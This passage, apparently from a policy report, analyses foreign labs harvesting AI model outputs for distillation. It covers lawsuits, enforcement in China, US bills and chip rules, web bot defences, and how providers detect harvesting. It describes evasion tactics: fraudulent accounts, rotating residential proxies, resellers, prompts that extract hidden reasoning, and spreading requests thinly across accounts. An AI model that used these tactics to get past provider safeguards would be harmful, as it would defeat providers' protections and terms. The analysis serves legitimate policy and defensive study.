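The harvester probably gains most by avoiding research costs, but courts disagree about when a plaintiff can recover the amount saved. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the Second Circuit threw out a $285 million award based on the development costs the defendant had avoided. TriZetto still had its secrets, they had kept their value, and the trial judge had already ordered the defendant to stop using them. Anthropic still has its traces too, so in New York it might have to show how much business it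 lost because a rival trained on them.

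## Can courts or governments reach harvesters abroad?

Most of the labs that providers accuse of harvesting are in China, so a provider that sues one needs it to appear in court or have assets the court can seize. No provider appears to have sued. By early December 2026, almost two years after OpenAI began investigating DeepSeek, there was no publicly known lawsuit by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google against a lab over distillation.

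### Why providers may have held back

The need for proof is probably part of the reason. To link accounts to a lab in court, a provider would need the kind of evidence that OpenAI declined to publish about Moonshot, citing security. A judge can let only the other side's lawyers see such evidence, but the provider would still risk revealing to harvesters how it caught them.

If the provider wants damages for the competing model, it also has to show that the lab trained on the answers. Louis Tompros, who teaches at Harvard Law School, explains in Harvard Law Today's *DeepSeek, ChatGPT, and the global fight for technological supremacy* that a lab might have queried ChatGPT directly or trained on ChatGPT text already on the internet. OpenAI's legal options depend on which happened.

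A lawsuit would also expose the provider to scrutiny, because each side can demand the other's documents. A harvester would certainly ask how the provider trained its own models and whether it had distilled anyone else's. That question would be awkward for an American lab after Elon Musk's testimony about xAI, and the answers would interest the authors and newspapers already suing AI companies.

The likely reward for suing is small. Anthropic's commercial terms limit contract damages to a year's fees, and money judgments are hard to collect in China. Lawsuits are also slow compared with AI development. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), so a three-year lawsuit would end about six models later. A provider that lost on copyright preemption would also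 weaken its training ban against every other customer.

### From complaint to judgment

Establishing jurisdiction is the easiest step. A harvester that accepted a provider's terms has usually agreed to be sued in California. Without a contract, the provider would have to show that the harvester deliberately aimed its conduct at the United States. That should not be difficult if the harvester sent millions of requests to an American company under false names, but it would be much harder to show for a lab that only bought transcripts from a broker in Asia.

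The provider then has to deliver the court papers. China belongs to the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on serving papers abroad, but does not let foreign plaintiffs serve them by mail. Plaintiffs must send translated papers through the Ministry of Justice in Beijing, which can take a year or more. American judges disagree about whether email is an acceptable substitute. In *Smart Study v. Acuteye-US* (2022), a federal judge in New York held that the treaty does not allow email service on defendants in China.

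A contract can avoid much of this delay. In *Rockefeller v. SinoType* (2020), two companies, one of them Chinese, had agreed to California jurisdiction and to notice by courier. The Chinese company ignored the proceedings, and the California Supreme Court held that the agreement had validly waived formal service under the treaty. The award at stake was more than $414 million. A provider could put a similar clause in its terms of service, though a judge might hesitate to enforce it against a defendant that had accepted the terms by clicking a button instead of negotiating them.

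Most of the evidence about training would be in China. Chinese law forbids foreign lawyers to take testimony there without permission, and the 2021 Data Security Law forbids companies to give foreign courts data stored in China without official approval. An American judge can order a lab to produce its records anyway. If the lab refuses, the judge can tell the jury to assume the records would have hurt the lab's case.

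That threat means little to a lab that never appears in court. The provider can then ask for a default judgment, in which the judge generally accepts the complaint's factual claims as true but still requires proof of the damages. A default would spare the provider from disclosing its own files, so an absent defendant might be easier to beat than one that fought back, though the provider would still have to collect the damages.

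### Collecting in China and elsewhere

The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments, but Chinese courts can enforce American ones on the basis of reciprocity, as a court in Wuhan did with a Los Angeles judgment in 2017. At the end of 2021, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance that generally made enforcement easier, but it does not apply to judgments about intellectual property or unfair competition. A contract judgment would therefore have a better chance than a trade secret judgment. A Chinese court can refuse to enforce either one if it considers enforcement harmful to national sovereignty, security or the public interest.

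An arbitration award would be easier to enforce. China and the United States both belong to the New York Convention, which lets courts refuse foreign awards only on narrow grounds, and a lower Chinese court needs approval from higher courts before it refuses one. OpenAI and Anthropic already send most disputes to arbitration. However, the accused lab would argue that it never agreed to arbitrate, because the accounts were in invented names. Anthropic's limit on damages also applies, so an award might be too small to be worth pursuing.

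A provider may do better against property outside mainland China. *Motorola v. Hytera* shows that a judge can put heavy pressure on a Chinese company that does business in America. Hytera had hired Motorola engineers who brought thousands of confidential documents, and in 2020 a Chicago jury awarded Motorola about $765 million, which judges later reduced. When Hytera pursued a parallel case in Shenzhen, the Chicago judge fined it $1 million a day and banned its radio sales worldwide. Hytera applied to withdraw the Chinese case, and an appeals court suspended the order about two weeks after the judge issued it.

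Alibaba is similarly exposed because its shares trade in New York and it has a cloud business in the United States. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and courts there can enforce a foreign money judgment if the defendant had agreed to the foreign court's jurisdiction. DeepSeek is privately owned and gives its models away, so a creditor would have much less to seize.

An order to delete the student model would be harder to enforce than an order to pay, because a judge can inspect a bank transfer but would largely have to rely on a Beijing lab's word that it had deleted the model. *The Law of Stop* (2026), an article about court orders against AI systems, explains that an outsider cannot readily confirm a deletion because anyone can copy the model quickly and further training may make a derivative hard to recognise.

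### Would a Chinese court help?

Chinese courts have often ruled against companies that took a competitor's data, usually under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law's general duty of good faith and business ethics. In 2016 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled against Maimai, a professional networking app. A developer agreement with Weibo, a social network, gave Maimai limited access to Weibo's API, but Maimai had collected users' job and education details without permission. It had to pay Weibo 2 million yuan, or about $300,000.

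A 2018 case in Hangzhou was closer to the resale of AI accounts, such as those for Claude. Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, sold merchants a subscription to its market data. A company called Meijing ran a service that let subscribers rent their logins to people who had not paid Taobao. The court held that this was unfair competition and awarded Taobao 2 million yuan in damages.

Chinese judges have also protected an AI model itself. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained a model that turned pictures of users into comic-style drawings, and a rival app introduced a filter whose model had nearly the same internal structure and parameters. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court held that copying the trained model was unfair competition. The ruling is of limited help to a provider whose outputs are harvested, because a student model has its own parameters and learns only from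 the teacher's answers. The provider could argue that a lab that distils avoids the cost of development, as the rival app's maker did, but the lab still has to do a good deal of the work.

Amendments that took effect on 15 October 2025 added a provision on data. A business may not use fraud, coercion or the evasion of technical controls to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if doing so harms that business and disrupts market competition. Using false identities appears to be fraud, and rotating through residential proxies appears to evade technical controls. The provision protects data that a company holds regardless of who wrote it, so it avoids the question of authorship that defeats a copyright claim in the United States.

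A lab could argue in its defense that the text did not exist until the lab's own prompts produced it, and that Anthropic has no business in China to harm because it refuses to sell Claude there. Anthropic could reply that Qwen and Kimi compete with Claude worldwide. Anthropic would have to rely mainly on its own logs for evidence, because Chinese courts don't order the broad exchange of documents that American courts do.

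Politics is the larger obstacle. On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral practice (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and a judge who ruled for Anthropic would be contradicting the ministry. Chinese law as written may suit a provider better than the CFAA does, but a provider would be unwise to expect much from it while the two governments are arguing about the same conduct.

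### Defendants within reach

Resellers are easier to disrupt than labs. In December 2024 Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its cloud, sued a group that had stolen customers' API keys and sold access to an image generator, which people used to make harmful pictures. Although Microsoft did not yet know who the defendants were, a federal judge in Virginia let it seize a website central to the operation. Two months later Microsoft named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The case was about stolen access and harmful images rather than distillation, but a provider could use the same procedure against a transfer station.

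Such a victory may not last. In December 2023 Microsoft obtained an order against a group that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. The group tried to rebuild, and Microsoft had to return to court the following year. An American court can also take away a reseller's .com address much more easily than a Chinese address.

Governments can act against proxy operators that break into other people's devices. In May 2024 the US Justice Department dismantled 911 S5, a residential proxy service that had infected home computers and routed traffic through more than 19 million internet addresses. Police in Singapore arrested its Chinese administrator, and the US Treasury imposed sanctions on him. A service that pays households to use their connections is harder to act against, since selling proxy access is not illegal in itself.

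Payment companies would probably not be liable for a reseller's conduct. In *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007), the Ninth Circuit ruled that card companies were not liable for processing payments to websites that sold infringing pictures. Payment companies can still be useful to a plaintiff, because American judges regularly freeze the payment accounts of Chinese sellers accused of counterfeiting. But the Supreme Court held in *Grupo Mexicano* (1999) that a judge cannot freeze a defendant's assets before judgment merely to secure contract damages, so a provider seeking a freeze would also need a claim that entitles it to the reseller's profits.

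Cloud companies are more useful as sources of evidence. An AI provider can sue unnamed defendants and then ask the court to order a cloud company to hand over the names, payment records and IP addresses behind the accounts used for harvesting.

Courts may also be able to reach the American subsidiaries of foreign companies. In 2022 Meta sued Octopus Data, the American subsidiary of a Chinese company, over a scraping service. But a subsidiary is generally not liable for what its parent did unless it took part, so a lab with an American office is not necessarily easy to sue. The reseller that Anthropic says MiniMax set up behind a shell company would be a better target, because it opened the accounts itself and needs a stable name and a way to receive money to keep its customers.

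### What the White House has done

The April memo from Michael Kratsios, formally called NSTM-4, commits the administration to share information with AI companies about foreign campaigns, help them coordinate, and develop defensive practices with them. Its only commitment on penalties is to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

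The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, objects in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the memo names no specific mechanism for punishing anyone and does not connect distillation to chip exports. The administration already has one in the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive goods or technology covered by US export controls. The Commerce Department can add a company without a new law, but as of October it had added none over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

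Two of the companies in Anthropic's September report were already on the Entity List for other reasons, SenseTime since 2019 and Zhipu since January 2025. Zhipu still harvested Claude's answers in the summer of 2026. The list mainly affects what American companies may ship, and a company on it can still reach Claude through a reseller.

### Two bills built on terms of service

The House bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), would create a process for identifying and punishing foreign harvesters. The Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act) copies much of the House bill but would make the penalties mandatory.

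Both bills define a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The harvester must also have done at least one of these things:

- bypassed technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic limits
- used fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- broken terms that specifically forbid using outputs to train or improve another model

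Officials may infer the purpose from evidence such as the volume of requests, coordinated accounts, or requests that match another model's development schedule. Training that complies with the provider's terms, or that the provider has expressly authorised, is not an attack.

The last condition on the list makes a company's terms of service part of what defines an attack. For example, a researcher in Toronto who opens a Gemini account in her own name, pays for it, and trains a spam filter on the answers, which Google's terms forbid, has carried out an attack as both bills define it. The bills cover any foreign person who conducts an attack, as well as companies from China and Russia, but they would not cover an American company that did the same thing. If Google deleted the clause from its terms, the researcher's training would be lawful.

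Nobody expects the US government to sanction her, but providers could widen or narrow a federal sanctions law by editing a web page, without Congress's approval.

The bills may also miss labs that buy recorded transcripts. The House version applies where the "querying" was improper, and these labs do not query the model themselves. The Senate version refers to improper "extraction", which leaves somewhat more room to include them. Both bills would cover foreign resellers that knowingly help companies get around a provider's location limits, but would exempt services that only help people in restricted countries reach the internet for free expression.

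Within 180 days of either bill becoming law, officials would have to assess who had carried out attacks. The government would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The House bill originally assigned this work to the State Department, but IAPS notes that the committee moved it to Commerce. The bills differ most in what would happen to the companies identified.

| | H.R. 8283, as introduced | BLADE Act |
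|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Officials vote on each company | Officials must add each company |
| Attacks that count for the Entity List | Only those after the first assessment | Earlier and later ones |
| Freezing US property and banning transactions | President may order it | President must order it |
| Waiver | None, since sanctions are optional | If the President certifies that it is in the national interest |

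Under the House bill as introduced, a company that harvested hundreds of millions of exchanges but stopped before the assessment was complete would not face a vote on adding it to the Entity List. The President could still freeze its property.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April 2026. In May, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031. Two senators from each party introduced the BLADE Act (S. 5252) on 5 August, and it went to the Banking Committee. Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the House bill on 15 November. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. Just Security thought the House bill might be added to the annual defence bill. Either bill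 will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

A milder proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would rely on voluntary standards instead of sanctions. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The agency would first have to define a distillation attack. In July lawmakers also introduced a bill to let AI companies share more threat information.

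### The argument over sanctions

Supporters say only a government can make harvesting expensive. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind American companies for "5 to 10% of the spend". FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that distillation is a loophole in chip controls, because a Chinese company can copy an American model's abilities instead of training its own model from scratch. Distillation may well let a lab get more out of the chips it has, though it doesn't replace them.

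Just Security prefers the House bill's optional sanctions to automatic ones. A President who can delay or withdraw a penalty can offer relief to a lab that stops harvesting. This seems a strong argument against the BLADE Act as written. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Act's mandatory sanctions would apply to Alibaba, and American investors would have to stop dealing in a very large company unless the President signed a waiver. The waiver gives the President some flexibility, but each one would have to be justified to Congress in writing.

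In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado supports the House bill but thinks federal sanctions should not depend on a company's terms of service, which vary between providers and change often. She would limit the definition to intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction. Her version would still cover the large campaigns Anthropic described in 2026, which relied on fraudulent accounts. It would leave out the researcher in Toronto, and probably a lab that bought transcripts from an app that had obtained them honestly. That looks like a reasonable tradeoff, especially since Congress could write a separate rule for buyers.

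Maldonado also worries that officials would rely on accusations from AI companies without verifying them, and wants a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list. The errors in the September advisory support her concern. Just Security, however, argues that a formal assessment would improve on the debate so far, which has relied on the targeted labs' own disclosures.

IAPS would go further than the House bill and have Congress deem these attacks connected to significant trade secret theft. That would help the President use a 2022 law that provides for sanctions against such theft. It would also let the government avoid deciding whether ordinary answers contain any trade secret.

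American companies would bear some of the burden. Cloud providers would have to check whether their customers belonged to a listed lab. According to Just Security, blocking sanctions would also raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

### Chips and countermeasures

The US measure with the clearest effect so far is a Commerce Department rule that does not require proof of distillation. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences for data centres abroad that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Zhipu's next flagship model is already late, partly because of better defences against distillation, and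 the rule could delay it further.

Anthropic argues that chip access and harvesting are connected, since a lab needs chips both to train models and to distil at scale. But chip controls also make harvested data more attractive, because a lab without enough chips to discover a technique by trial and error has more reason to copy another lab's results. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs as China tries to offset the controls.

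China has promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States uses distillation as a pretext to suppress its AI companies. The Ministry of Commerce also accuses Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. China hasn't said what the countermeasures would be. One of several options is its 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets a Chinese company sue a business that helps carry out discriminatory foreign sanctions against it. An American cloud or payment company with operations in China could then be penalized in the United States for serving Alibaba and sued in China for refusing.

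The amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law also applies to conduct abroad that harms Chinese businesses, so a Chinese lab could try to sue an American company for distilling its model. Anthropic has little to lose in China, but China could hurt American manufacturers that sell there or depend on its rare earths more. Those manufacturers would have good reason to lobby the President for a waiver.

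## What has two decades of bot detection achieved?

Most websites try to block scrapers rather than sue them, and over two decades they have built up a long series of defences. AI providers use several of these defences against harvesters. Each one checks something about a visitor that should separate people from bots, such as an internet address or the ability to read distorted letters. Attackers have usually responded by buying or imitating whatever is checked, so the defences raise their costs but seldom stop them.

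### Asking bots to stay out

The simplest defence is the robots.txt file, which lists the pages bots should leave alone. It doesn't inconvenience ordinary visitors, but bots can easily ignore it. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports that 12.7% of top sites still use it to tell AI crawlers by name to stay away, and another 27.2% use it to tell all bots to stay away. Zyte sells scraping services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

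Researchers disagree about how many AI crawlers obey robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises one study that found major AI crawlers generally respect it, and another that found only moderate compliance, with some violations by bots posing as somebody else's crawler. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bots' requests in the second quarter of 2025 went to pages that robots.txt disallowed, four times the earlier rate. Digiday reported that the figure had reached 30% by the fourth quarter. TollBit sells websites a way to charge bots, so it benefits if publishers are alarmed.

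Part of that increase comes from a dispute about what the file covers. PPC Land reports that OpenAI, Google and Perplexity say the file may not apply when a person asks an AI system to fetch a page, while Anthropic says all its bots obey it. In December 2025, OpenAI removed its promise to comply on such visits. TollBit's count can therefore include companies that believe they follow the rules.

### Counting requests by address

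Every request comes from an internet address, so a website can count requests and cut off any address that exceeds, say, 100 pages an hour. This worked fairly well when scrapers ran on a few rented servers. A website could also block whole data centres, since hardly anyone browses the web from one. The main drawback for users was that people on a university or mobile network often share an address, so one heavy user could get the others blocked.

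Residential proxies, which route requests through home devices, badly weakened limits on requests per address. If each address is limited to 100 pages an hour, a scraper needs more than 400 addresses to collect a million pages in a day. A scraper that rents access to two million home devices can collect as many by sending one request through every second device, so no address looks busy. Blocking those addresses may also shut out the website's customers, because each address belongs to a household.

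Households often don't know that their internet connections are being used as proxies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) explains that some devices come with malware already installed, while others join a proxy network when the owner downloads an app containing hidden proxy code. Websites may then flag or block the owner's own traffic.

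In January 2026 Google went to court to seize the domains that controlled the devices in IPIDEA, one of the largest of these networks, and added automatic protections to Android phones, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). Dubois's *Google Disrupts 10+ IPIDEA-Related Chinese Proxy Providers* cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that the network would lose more than nine million devices. IPIDEA was popular with criminals and spies as well as scrapers. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that Google saw over 550 threat groups use it in a single week that month.

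Google Threat Intelligence Group found that proxy operators who lost their own devices adapted by buying capacity from competitors, in effect becoming resellers. On 2 July, Google acted with the FBI and others against a second network, NetNut. NetNut had at least two million devices and let other companies sell access to them under their own brands. Google expects this action to have wider effects than the first, but says that the industry appears to be expanding rapidly and that Google will have to target several connected networks together.

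Device counts are an imperfect measure of success because scrapers care about the price of proxy traffic, which Google's July announcement does not report. If the two operations doubled that price, they achieved a lot even though the proxy trade survived.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that should be easy for a person and hard for a machine, such as reading distorted letters or finding the traffic lights in a photograph. Websites have used CAPTCHAs widely since about 2003. Attackers can write software to solve the puzzles or pay people to solve them, and a CAPTCHA can't keep out a bot when a person solves the puzzle for it.

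In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,400 people through Amazon's online piecework marketplace and had them solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the types popular websites used. They compared the results with those of the fastest attacks in earlier research.

| Type of CAPTCHA | People's time (seconds) | People's accuracy | Bots' time (seconds) | Bots' accuracy |
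|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA, images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha, images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest, slider | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

The comparison is rougher than the table suggests, because the people and the bots didn't face the same puzzles. For distorted text, human "accuracy" is how often participants agreed with each other, and overall agreement rises from 65% to 85% if capitalization is ignored. The checkbox figure matches the share of participants to whom Google showed only a checkbox, 85% on the easy setting and 71% on the hard one. If that is where the figure comes from, it measures how often Google trusted a real person without also giving them an image puzzle, as it did for the other 15–29%. Even with these caveats, CAPTCHAs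 fail as a test, since the bots in the earlier papers passed at least as often as people did.

The puzzles also drive people away. In a follow-up study, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up before the end, even though Searles and colleagues were paying them. They had to solve ten CAPTCHAs, so a website that shows one would presumably lose fewer people. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), which followed more than 3,600 users for 13 months, concluded that websites should retire the checkbox-and-images version of reCAPTCHA.

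General-purpose AI agents at first did worse than the specialised bots. *CaptchaMind* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best agents solved around 40% of the puzzles, far fewer than people did. Agents can probably do better now. *CaptchaMind* also supplies 16,000 generated puzzles for training better solvers.

Agents have also made it less useful to test whether a visitor is human, as CAPTCHAs do. A shopper who uses Perplexity's Comet assistant on Amazon is a real customer, but a bot does some of the browsing. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, according to HUMAN Security figures in Fortune (2026). The starting point was very low, and *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) notes that agents were still a tiny percentage of AI-driven traffic in 2025.

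Fortune also reported in July that bots had passed half of all web traffic. Cloudflare's chief executive had predicted in March that this would not happen until the end of 2027. Both Cloudflare and HUMAN Security sell bot defences. TollBit, which counts only AI visits to its customers' sites, found one for every 31 human visits at the end of 2025, up from one for every 50 in the second quarter. The totals depend heavily on what each company counts, but all three report growth, and a website that blocks every bot will increasingly block customers who use bots to visit it.

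### Checking the browser and making it work

A browser fingerprinting script collects details such as the browser version, screen size, fonts and graphics hardware. The combination is often unusual enough to identify a machine after its IP address changes. Inconsistent details can also expose automation software that imitates a browser. Attackers therefore have to run real browsers, which takes much more computing power than fetching bare pages, and keep changing the details those browsers report.

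Fingerprinting reduces users' privacy, because advertisers can use the same technique to track them. Users who try to avoid tracking tend to look suspicious. Searles and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that people who use Tor, a browser that conceals its user's location, get more and harder CAPTCHAs.

Behavioural scoring adds evidence about what the visitor does. The software combines signals such as mouse movements, typing and the time between pages into a score, and the website decides which scores to accept. Most people never notice, which makes this much less annoying than a puzzle, but someone who scores badly may never find out why a page won't load. A bot has to slow down to a human pace to pass, so the scraper needs more bots to collect the same amount. Google has more data for this kind of work than almost anyone, but it still sued SerpApi for allegedly getting past its SearchGuard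 system.

With proof of work, a website sends the visitor's computer a calculation instead of trying to identify who is visiting. The computer can solve it only by trial and error, but the website can check the answer instantly. For example, the computer may have to find a number that a standard formula scrambles into a result starting with 20 zeros in binary. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, so 20 zeros take about a million attempts.

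Computing is too cheap for proof of work to impose a serious cost on a scraper collecting millions of pages without also burdening someone reading ten. If each page takes one second of processor time, a million pages take about 278 hours, which costs roughly $10 at four cents an hour. Making the work a hundred times harder would raise the scraper's bill to about $1,000, but every visitor would then wait more than a minute and a half for each page, and longer on an old phone. Proof of work is better at slowing a crawler that would otherwise overload a small website than at protecting valuable content.

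### Logins and payment

A login wall lets in only visitors with accounts, so its cost to an attacker depends on what the website requires to open one. A script can open thousands of accounts if an email address is enough, but a phone number or payment card usually costs money. Users have to hand over personal details, and the website loses casual visitors and often its place in search results, so many publishers keep at least some pages open. A login can also improve the website's position in court, as hiQ's fake accounts showed.

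Some websites have started charging bots instead. Under paid crawling, a bot that identifies itself can pay a small fee for each page, while people still read for free. Hits on TollBit's paywall grew by around 360% between the first and second quarters of 2025, but a hit means that a website sent a bot to the paywall, whether or not the bot paid. Bot operators have little reason to pay for a page that they can get free by posing as a person, so paid crawling still depends on the other defences.

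### The BOTS Act

Ticket sellers use many of these defences, and since 2016 the federal Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, has made it illegal to circumvent the technical measures they use to enforce posted purchase limits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, and state attorneys general can enforce the law, but ticket sellers can't sue under it. The fine can reach $53,000 each time a broker exceeds a limit, according to WSOC TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026).

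For years the government barely used the law. The FTC brought its first cases in January 2021, against three New York brokers. They agreed to a judgment of more than $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest. In March 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to make the law a priority, Claims Journal (2025) reports. The next case came that August. The National Consumers League pointed out that this was only the second time the agency had enforced the law in nearly a decade.

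In August 2025, the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker. The FTC alleges that the company used more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts, along with invented names, thousands of card numbers and proxy services. For one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six tickets per buyer, it allegedly bought 273 tickets through 49 accounts. Key replied that the BOTS Act didn't apply because it had not used bots.

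In April 2026 the judge in *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), in the US District Court for the District of Maryland, rejected that argument because the Act covers "any person" who circumvents the controls. He also held that the law applies however strictly the ticket seller enforces its own rules. The FTC still has to prove its allegations. One of the men it is suing had already signed a settlement with Washington State in 2018 over circumventing Ticketmaster's controls.

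Two more cases against brokers followed in 2026. In July the FTC settled with Elite Events, which had allegedly employed hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to buy tickets through accounts with false details. The penalty was $10.7 million, of which the company and its owners will pay $300,000. In October the government sued REPS, a San Diego broker, saying it had bought 18.5 million tickets since 2022. REPS allegedly used about 1,300 accounts to buy 7,624 tickets for a single Beyoncé concert (Giacomazzo, 2026, *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert*).

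The Act did not deter these brokers while the government was hardly enforcing it. According to the FTC, Elite's owners boasted about their circumvention software in a television documentary in April 2025. It is too early to judge the recent crackdown, because tickets for most of the concerts in these cases went on sale before it began. The small sums that defendants actually pay are not encouraging. However, the settlement also bans Elite's owners from using multiple accounts to get around ticket limits and from buying with a card in anyone else's name. Those bans may matter more than the fine if the FTC checks that the owners obey them.

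The government has also sued Ticketmaster, alleging that it knowingly let brokers evade its limits. Ticketmaster can collect a fee both when a broker buys a ticket and when the broker resells it on Ticketmaster's own site. The FTC cites internal messages in which executives allegedly chose to avoid stronger defences. A judge refused to dismiss the case in September 2026 (Houghton, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*, 2026). Ticketmaster says the lawsuit is misguided, and its parent company told the court in October that the case was a "perversion" of the Act (Houghton, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*, 2026).

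If the FTC is right, better technology would not have solved the problem, because the company running the defences profited when they failed. An AI provider has a stronger reason to stop harvesters, since it may lose customers to the student model. But cloud platforms and aggregators earn money from traffic whoever sends it, and have less to lose if a harvester gets through.

### What carries over to AI models

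Experience on the web suggests that a defence lasts longer when it depends on something attackers can't cheaply multiply. Attackers can rent home IP addresses cheaply and pay people very little to solve CAPTCHAs. Verified identities are harder to obtain in bulk. Payment cards are less reliable than they seem, because a broker can generate thousands of virtual card numbers from a few real card accounts. Checking who owns each card is therefore much more effective than checking that each user account has a different one.

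Identity checks are also more effective when bans are fast. Suppose stricter checks raised the cost of a usable fake account to a hypothetical $100. On Alibaba's peak day, each account sent about 850 exchanges to Claude. At that rate, an account that lasted a month would add less than half a cent to the cost of each exchange. If Anthropic closed every account after one day, the added cost would be about 12 cents, and Alibaba would need roughly 178,000 accounts, costing nearly $18 million, to collect 151 million exchanges.

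Cheap accounts let a harvester spread its requests thinly, and the same check would make that very expensive. The users OpenAI noticed on 24 and 25 July averaged four prompts each, so at $100 per account, each prompt would have cost $25.

But a higher price may not stop an AI lab as easily as it would stop a ticket broker. By the government's figures, REPS made about $121 million in profit on $1.3 billion of ticket purchases. That is less than 10%, so a modest rise in costs could have wiped out the profit. A lab doesn't resell what it collects, so it can justify paying up to what the data would cost to produce another way, such as by hiring mathematicians to write out solutions. That could be far more than a few cents per exchange. The lab may also switch to buying recorded transcripts, as proxy operators bought capacity from their competitors when Google disabled their devices.

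API customers already need accounts, so a provider can require identity checks for all API access without affecting its search rankings. Charging for each exchange also works like proof of work, except that the provider receives the money unless the card is stolen.

Other bot-detection methods from the web don't transfer well to APIs. An API's legitimate customers are programs, which have no mouse movements to analyse and can't reasonably be expected to solve a puzzle. Fingerprinting and behavioural scoring remain useful on a chat website or a sign-up page, but once a customer has an API key, the provider can't treat automation as a sign of misuse. There is also no obvious equivalent of the six-ticket limit, because some legitimate customers send millions of requests.

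An AI provider's largest advantage is that it can read its exchanges with users, including their questions and any instructions about how the model should answer. A website that serves a page of flight prices usually learns only that somebody requested it, and a traveller and a scraper may request the same page. How much reading the exchanges helps depends on whether harvesters ask for things that ordinary customers don't.

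## Can a provider tell harvesting from ordinary heavy use?

A provider can seldom recognise harvesting from one request, or even from everything one account sends. Its best evidence comes from groups of accounts that behave alike, but it has to find them among a very large number of ordinary customers, some of whom also behave alike.

### One request

In February Anthropic published an approximate version of a prompt that harvesters had used repeatedly. It tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with complete and transparent reasoning. A consultant might use the same prompt to analyze a client's sales. It becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

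Most requests from harvesters are equally ordinary. When DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, the requests could have come from a teacher grading essays. The difference is what the customer does with the answers, which the provider doesn't see.

Attempts to extract hidden reasoning are easier to recognise, because few customers need it, and Anthropic has built classifiers to detect them. Some are still hard to tell from ordinary use. For example, some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which a maths teacher preparing a solution sheet might also ask for.

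A provider can respond to a single doubtful request without banning the customer. *RAPID* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a detector on Claude Fable 5 flags a request as distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 may answer it instead. Anthropic can also make a customer it suspects verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

### One account

A provider can also count how much each account sends. The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed suggest that a simple per-account limit would miss most harvesting.

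| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 850 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | under 6 |
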